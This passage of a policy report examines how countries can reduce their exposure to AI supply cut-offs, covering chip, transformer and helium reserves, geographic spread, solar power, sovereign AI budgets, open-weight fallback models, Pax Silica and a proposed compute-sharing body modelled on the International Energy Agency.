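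Different parties control the chokepoints that CSIS describes, which limits what any one party can do. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the United States has many of the leading chip designers, software companies and clouds but relies on Asia for manufacturing, memory and packaging. In 2025, China was able to respond to American chip controls by withholding rare earths. The same arrangement is riskier for users, because an AI service needs all of its inputs at once. If it has six inputs and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of serious interruption in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. By contrast, oil from one country can replace oil from another.

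### What oil states learned about ownership

Yew and colleagues compare the "sovereign" clouds and data centres that companies now sell to governments with the concessions that gave British and American companies control of Middle Eastern oil in the twentieth century. Under a concession, a company bought the exclusive right to extract oil from a territory. The Iraq Petroleum Company was Iraqi in name, but foreign companies took the profits. In Iran, the company that is now BP calculated the government's royalties with elaborate formulas, which confined disputes to terms that its own accountants had set.

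New kinds of contract replaced concessions in the 1970s and gave the producing states more authority on paper. That authority was often token, because many states could not inspect or understand what the companies were doing. The states also remained dependent after nationalisation, because local staff had learned to operate particular suppliers' machines while engineering and research stayed abroad.

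A host can do more with very little expertise than that history suggests. In October 1973 American companies still owned most of Aramco, which produced Saudi Arabia's oil, and King Faisal could stop its shipments to the United States with an order. A government that controls the territory can stop a supply, but it needs engineers, spare parts and software to run one. Similarly, a government can tax, inspect or shut a foreign company's data centre on its territory. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it doesn't automatically control the models the company trains there, and that any model running locally falls behind without updates from its developer.

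Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Oil companies came to a country for its oil, while AI companies bring the valuable equipment with them and sell its use to the host. This further weakens the host's bargaining position. A state that seized an oilfield could expect to pump from it for decades, but a state that seized a data centre would have chips that their owner had planned to replace within four years, and only the previous owner's suppliers could replace them.

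Buying the chips outright also leaves some of the dependence in place. Yew and colleagues cite NeMo, Nvidia's software for building and running AI models. Anyone can read its code, but a customer who uses it for a live service needs a licence that starts at 4,500 dollars per chip per year. For a 100 MW site with nearly 40,000 chips, that list price comes to almost 180 million dollars a year, more than the site would spend on electricity in the Carnegie model. A large buyer would surely negotiate a discount, and could use other software if its engineers knew how.

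## Ways to reduce exposure to a cut-off

Each protection works against only some kinds of cut-off, so a government has to decide which kinds to guard against before it spends money. A country that owns its chips doesn't have to worry about a closed cloud account, but a drone could still destroy the chips. A country with a year's gas in storage would still have lost access to Fable 5 in June.

### Spare chips, transformers and helium

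Spare chips would help against an export ban or a blockade of Taiwan, but they lose value quickly in storage. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, the computing equipment for 100 MW costs about 3.2 billion dollars and loses roughly a quarter of that value each year, even in its boxes. Boxed chips also would not help a customer whose cloud account closes, because that customer needs machines with power and cooling. Keeping a finished 100 MW site idle for such emergencies would cost nearly 200 million dollars a month in lost revenue.

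Operators could keep the machines they would normally retire. Old chips use more electricity for the same work, but electricity is a small part of the cost, and during a ban no new chips would need the space.

A spare transformer protects against a breakdown or a strike on a substation, and sites can cut the cost by sharing spares. Suppose 20 sites use the same design, a replacement takes two years, and each site has a 4 per cent chance of losing a transformer in that time. Three shared spares, rather than 20, would be enough about 99 per cent of the time. But the owners would have to agree on a design, and the failures would have to be unrelated. A drone campaign could use up all three spares in a night. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments offer tax incentives, loans or guaranteed purchases to raise transformer production, provided that a lack of investment is the main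 obstacle. Such support would do less to relieve a shortage of skilled workers.

Helium stocks cover the loss of one producer, such as Qatar. Because liquid helium boils off, recycling may do more than bigger tanks. A chip factory that uses 100 units a day and holds 1,200 can last 12 days without deliveries, or 30 days if it recaptures 60 units a day. The main argument against recycling is that the owner has to pay for the recovery equipment even in years when helium is cheap and plentiful. More helium would do little for Taiwan in a full blockade, because its factories would probably run short of power first.

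### Distance, concrete and air defence

Spreading work across distant regions protects against strikes, floods and local blackouts, but it requires spare capacity. If a service needs 100 MW and must survive the loss of any one region, two regions need 100 MW each, while five need only 25 MW each because any four can carry the load. In general, n regions need spare capacity equal to 1/(n − 1) of the load, which is 100 per cent for two regions and 25 per cent for five. At almost 40 million dollars a megawatt, the spare 25 MW in the five-region case costs about 1 billion dollars.

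Keeping copies in distant regions does not protect against an order like the one that removed Fable 5 from every region at once. Data residency laws can also rule out copies abroad.

Stronger buildings and air defence protect only against armed attack. Concrete costs little compared with the chips inside, though the extra construction time may be expensive. A bunker still needs power lines and transformers, which usually stand in the open. Owners can't normally buy air defence, so a government has to choose whether its interceptors guard a data centre or a power station. Guarding a data centre with missiles might also strengthen an enemy's claim that the site is a military target, which is how Iran justified its strike in Bahrain.

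### Power that needs no imported fuel

Wind and solar power protect against a fuel embargo or a closed strait. Just Security argues that a solar panel, once installed, produces power for 25 to 30 years from sunshine that no foreign government can withhold. It cites a finding that 91 per cent of large renewable projects commissioned in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant.

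Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries come largely from China, which is a common objection to relying on them. Just Security accepts this and calls for other suppliers. If Beijing stopped selling panels, the installed ones would keep working, just as chips do under an export ban. Hidden communication devices like those reported in some Chinese inverters are a more serious worry, because they might let a foreign state switch off working panels. Buyers can choose inverters from elsewhere, probably at a higher price.

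A bigger drawback of solar power is that data centres also run at night. A 100 MW site uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so the site needs 400 MW of them, plus batteries holding about 1,600 megawatt-hours for the 16 hours with little sun. Three dull days at half output would leave it 3,600 megawatt-hours short, more than twice what the batteries hold. Most owners would cover such spells from the grid or with gas turbines, which would require some imported fuel, but little enough to store. Solar farms also need a lot of land, and one developer told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permits were the main obstacle to supplying data centres this way.

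### What small and middle powers can afford

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for national control over the AI systems a country relies on. Woodward and Rogoyski think only the United States and China can realistically train leading models, since a single training run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 on current trends. For everyone else they recommend several layers of protection: negotiated guarantees of access, running models at home, open models as a fallback, computing shared with neighbours, trained people and ordinary cyber security. They give rough costs for the parts that a country with little AI capability could buy:

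| Form of control | What the country pays for | Cost in dollars | Protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Servers under national control for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions | Withdrawal of a foreign model |
| Data and law | Authority over sensitive data and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal | Foreign access to data |
| National models | Adapting open models to local languages and needs | Under 10 million per model | Neglect by global suppliers |
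| Testing and skills | Independent tests of models, trained staff | Tens of millions a year | Inability to judge or use AI |

Two hundred million dollars would buy about 5 MW of AI computing, roughly the size of Isambard-AI, Britain's public supercomputer in Bristol. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much power. A country with 5 MW could keep AI running in its tax offices and hospitals during a cut-off, but not across its whole economy.

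Larger national programmes often leave countries dependent on American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The think tank concludes that countries that build data centres to escape American clouds mostly end up relying on another part of the American supply chain. Canada has committed 2 billion dollars to its programme, but American cloud companies still operate key sites, according to Just Security. Domestic ownership doesn't guarantee that a provider will survive, either. Sim and colleagues point to UKCloud, a British-owned provider that collapsed.

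Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a formula that helps explain why buying machines is not enough. Their model, which they built to show how a planner should divide a budget, treats control as a matter of degree:

M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C, up to a maximum of 1

M is control over models, x is spending on them, and a is how well the country turns money into capability. D and C measure control over data and computing on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is how strongly they reinforce each other. If θ is 0.5, a country that buys a lot of computing but neglects its data, with C at 0.9 and D at 0.1, gains 0.045 from the last term. A country with both at 0.5 gains 0.125, nearly three times as much. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the formula expresses an argument and can't be used to set a budget.

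National data centres also use local water and power. In *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) count more than $200 billion in commitments announced by governments across the Global South. They estimate that a cluster of 1,024 chips would emit 14,330 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's grid and 412 tonnes in Sweden. In the UAE, the same cluster could evaporate 34 million litres of cooling water a year. That would meet the daily needs of only 940 people, and immersing the chips in a cooling liquid would save 98 per cent of it. The water problem therefore looks solvable, but electricity is harder to spare in a country that already rations it.

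### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most direct protection against an order like the one in June, because nobody can recall a copy that a ministry has stored. A closed model licensed to run on domestic servers gives less protection, because the developer's government can still block the licence or the updates.

Open models have become good enough to be a serious fallback. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and British and American government testers tried it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the scores overstate the help paying customers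 would get from them. Woodward and Rogoyski think older or weaker models are adequate for much defensive work, such as reviewing code and sorting through logs, but warn that defenders would fall behind attackers who had better ones.

Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run its K3 model. At about 100,000 dollars a chip, including its share of the building, one copy needs about 6 million dollars of equipment. That copy would serve a limited number of users, so a government would need many more chips to replace a popular service. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping the weights and enough machines in the country and regularly practising the switch to them, since a foreign website or hosting service can be closed as easily as an account.

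Access to new open models is less secure than access to copies users already have. China could stop its companies from publishing their best work. In July, Microsoft, Nvidia and many smaller companies protested after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open models. If either government acted, users could keep the models they had, but those would become outdated.

### Guarantees of access

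Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and an open model. In practice the producing countries are the United States and China, and few defence ministries would accept a supplier from the other side. An open Chinese model run on a ministry's own servers is easier to accept because the developer never sees the data.

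Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Such a guarantee would cost little money, and it is the only protection here aimed directly at a supplier's government. But that government could break it in a crisis, and Woodward and Rogoyski say such assurances are never fully credible, even between allies. They suggest adding rights to buy replacement supplies, so that the customer would still have some recourse if the promise failed.

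### Pax Silica and the compute coalition

The best-known agreement so far is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies* describes its aim as reducing "coercive dependencies". According to Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed the founding declaration, and 25 had signed by August 2026.

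In June the United States committed $50 million in assistance and announced Pax Pass, a platform meant to help AI supplies move between members (*US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026)). The money would buy a little over 1 MW of AI computing. On 15 November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups, including ones on supply chains and on security and resilience (Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026)). Members would also share information on where they need more suppliers (Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect*).

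That could help against Chinese pressure on metals, because several buyers can support a new refinery that none would pay for alone. It would help much less against an American cut-off, because the United States leads the group. Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to the companies that are hardest to replace, were not among the ten signatories in November. The Netherlands had joined the wider initiative in June, and Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Taiwan as a guest.

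Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies on compute, a loose network with no central institution. Members would approve one another's data-centre investments quickly, invest together in minerals and perhaps get better access to American chips. Spreading sites across member countries would reduce the damage from a war or a hostile host state. Unlike Pax Silica, which includes Qatar and the UAE, the coalition would avoid relying heavily on the Gulf.

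### An International Energy Agency for AI

Just Security suggests following the model of the International Energy Agency, whose members hold oil reserves equal to 90 days of imports and act together in a shortage. It proposes agreements to guarantee access and reduce the risk of a cut-off, but doesn't specify what members would hold in reserve. Computing time could not serve as the reserve, because unused hours can't be saved for later.

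Member countries could pause computing work that can wait and lend the machines to a member that loses capacity. Suppose five members each run 200 MW of AI computing and use 30 per cent of it for training and experiments. If an attack destroyed 150 MW in one of them, the other four could pause up to 240 MW of that work and lend machines to the fifth for urgent work, such as that of hospitals and banks. By the figures of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, 150 MW of computing earns nearly 300 million dollars a month, so the members would have to agree beforehand who pays. They would also need to agree on a trigger for lending, like the 7 per cent loss of supply in the oil treaty, and keep copies of one another's essential data and models.

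The body could also keep ordinary stocks. Three months' worth of the world's gallium would cost under 500 million dollars even at the record price, and members could share spare transformers. Open models would be the easiest to share, because the owner can give away a copy and keep the original.

The arrangement would work best after an attack or accident in one country. It would work less well in a worldwide chip shortage, because every member would want to use its own machines. It would be weakest against a cut-off by the US government, because one order could stop American operators from taking part.

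Computing time goes to a named user, unlike oil released from a reserve, so a club could easily refuse outsiders. That would make members more willing to pay, and give outsiders more reason to see the club as a threat.

### Whether protection makes things worse

Some observers already see Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in chips, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) article on India's membership. The Elcano Royal Institute describes Pax Silica's aim as drawing a political and material perimeter around the industry. The State Department says it isn't meant to isolate anyone, but Beijing has to judge what members could do together. The November declaration also committed its signatories to stronger safeguards against the transfer of sensitive AI technology.

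Protection against a cut-off can also weaken deterrence. If China no longer needed Taiwan's chips, it would have one less reason not to attack, so Fishman argues for letting China stay dependent. But Russia's gas trade is evidence against relying on dependence to prevent war, since Russia invaded Ukraine even though Europe was its best customer. The danger also depends on the kind of protection. Unlike a stock of gallium, which threatens nobody, a joint chip embargo is meant to hurt its target.

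A related objection is that coalitions entrench the leading powers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the coalition they propose would "bind the free world into the U.S. technology ecosystem". Members would be better protected against China but more exposed to decisions in Washington. The UAE accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips.

Just Security and Sim and colleagues argue that a country is safer if others can't do without it than if it tries to make everything itself. The Dutch company ASML has no rival in making the most advanced chipmaking machines, and it sells about 40 of them a year, starting at around 220 million dollars each. Anyone who cut the Netherlands off from AI would have to consider losing access to those machines.

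Yet Sim and colleagues also show that this leverage gives the Dutch government little freedom. American policy has shaped its decisions on exports, and the country relies on the United States for its defence. ASML has so few big customers that cutting off one of its main markets could ruin it. Each threat to cut off supply would also encourage buyers to develop their own machines. Sim and colleagues conclude that the Netherlands should hold its leverage in reserve, within alliances. China's success with rare earths in 2025 suggests that being an indispensable supplier is more useful to a large state that can give orders to its companies and withstand retaliation.

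Few countries have a company like ASML, but Sim and colleagues think Europe could still gain a similar position in parts for quantum computers, where no supplier yet dominates. This leverage would deter only governments that need the product, and it would not prevent disruption from an earthquake.
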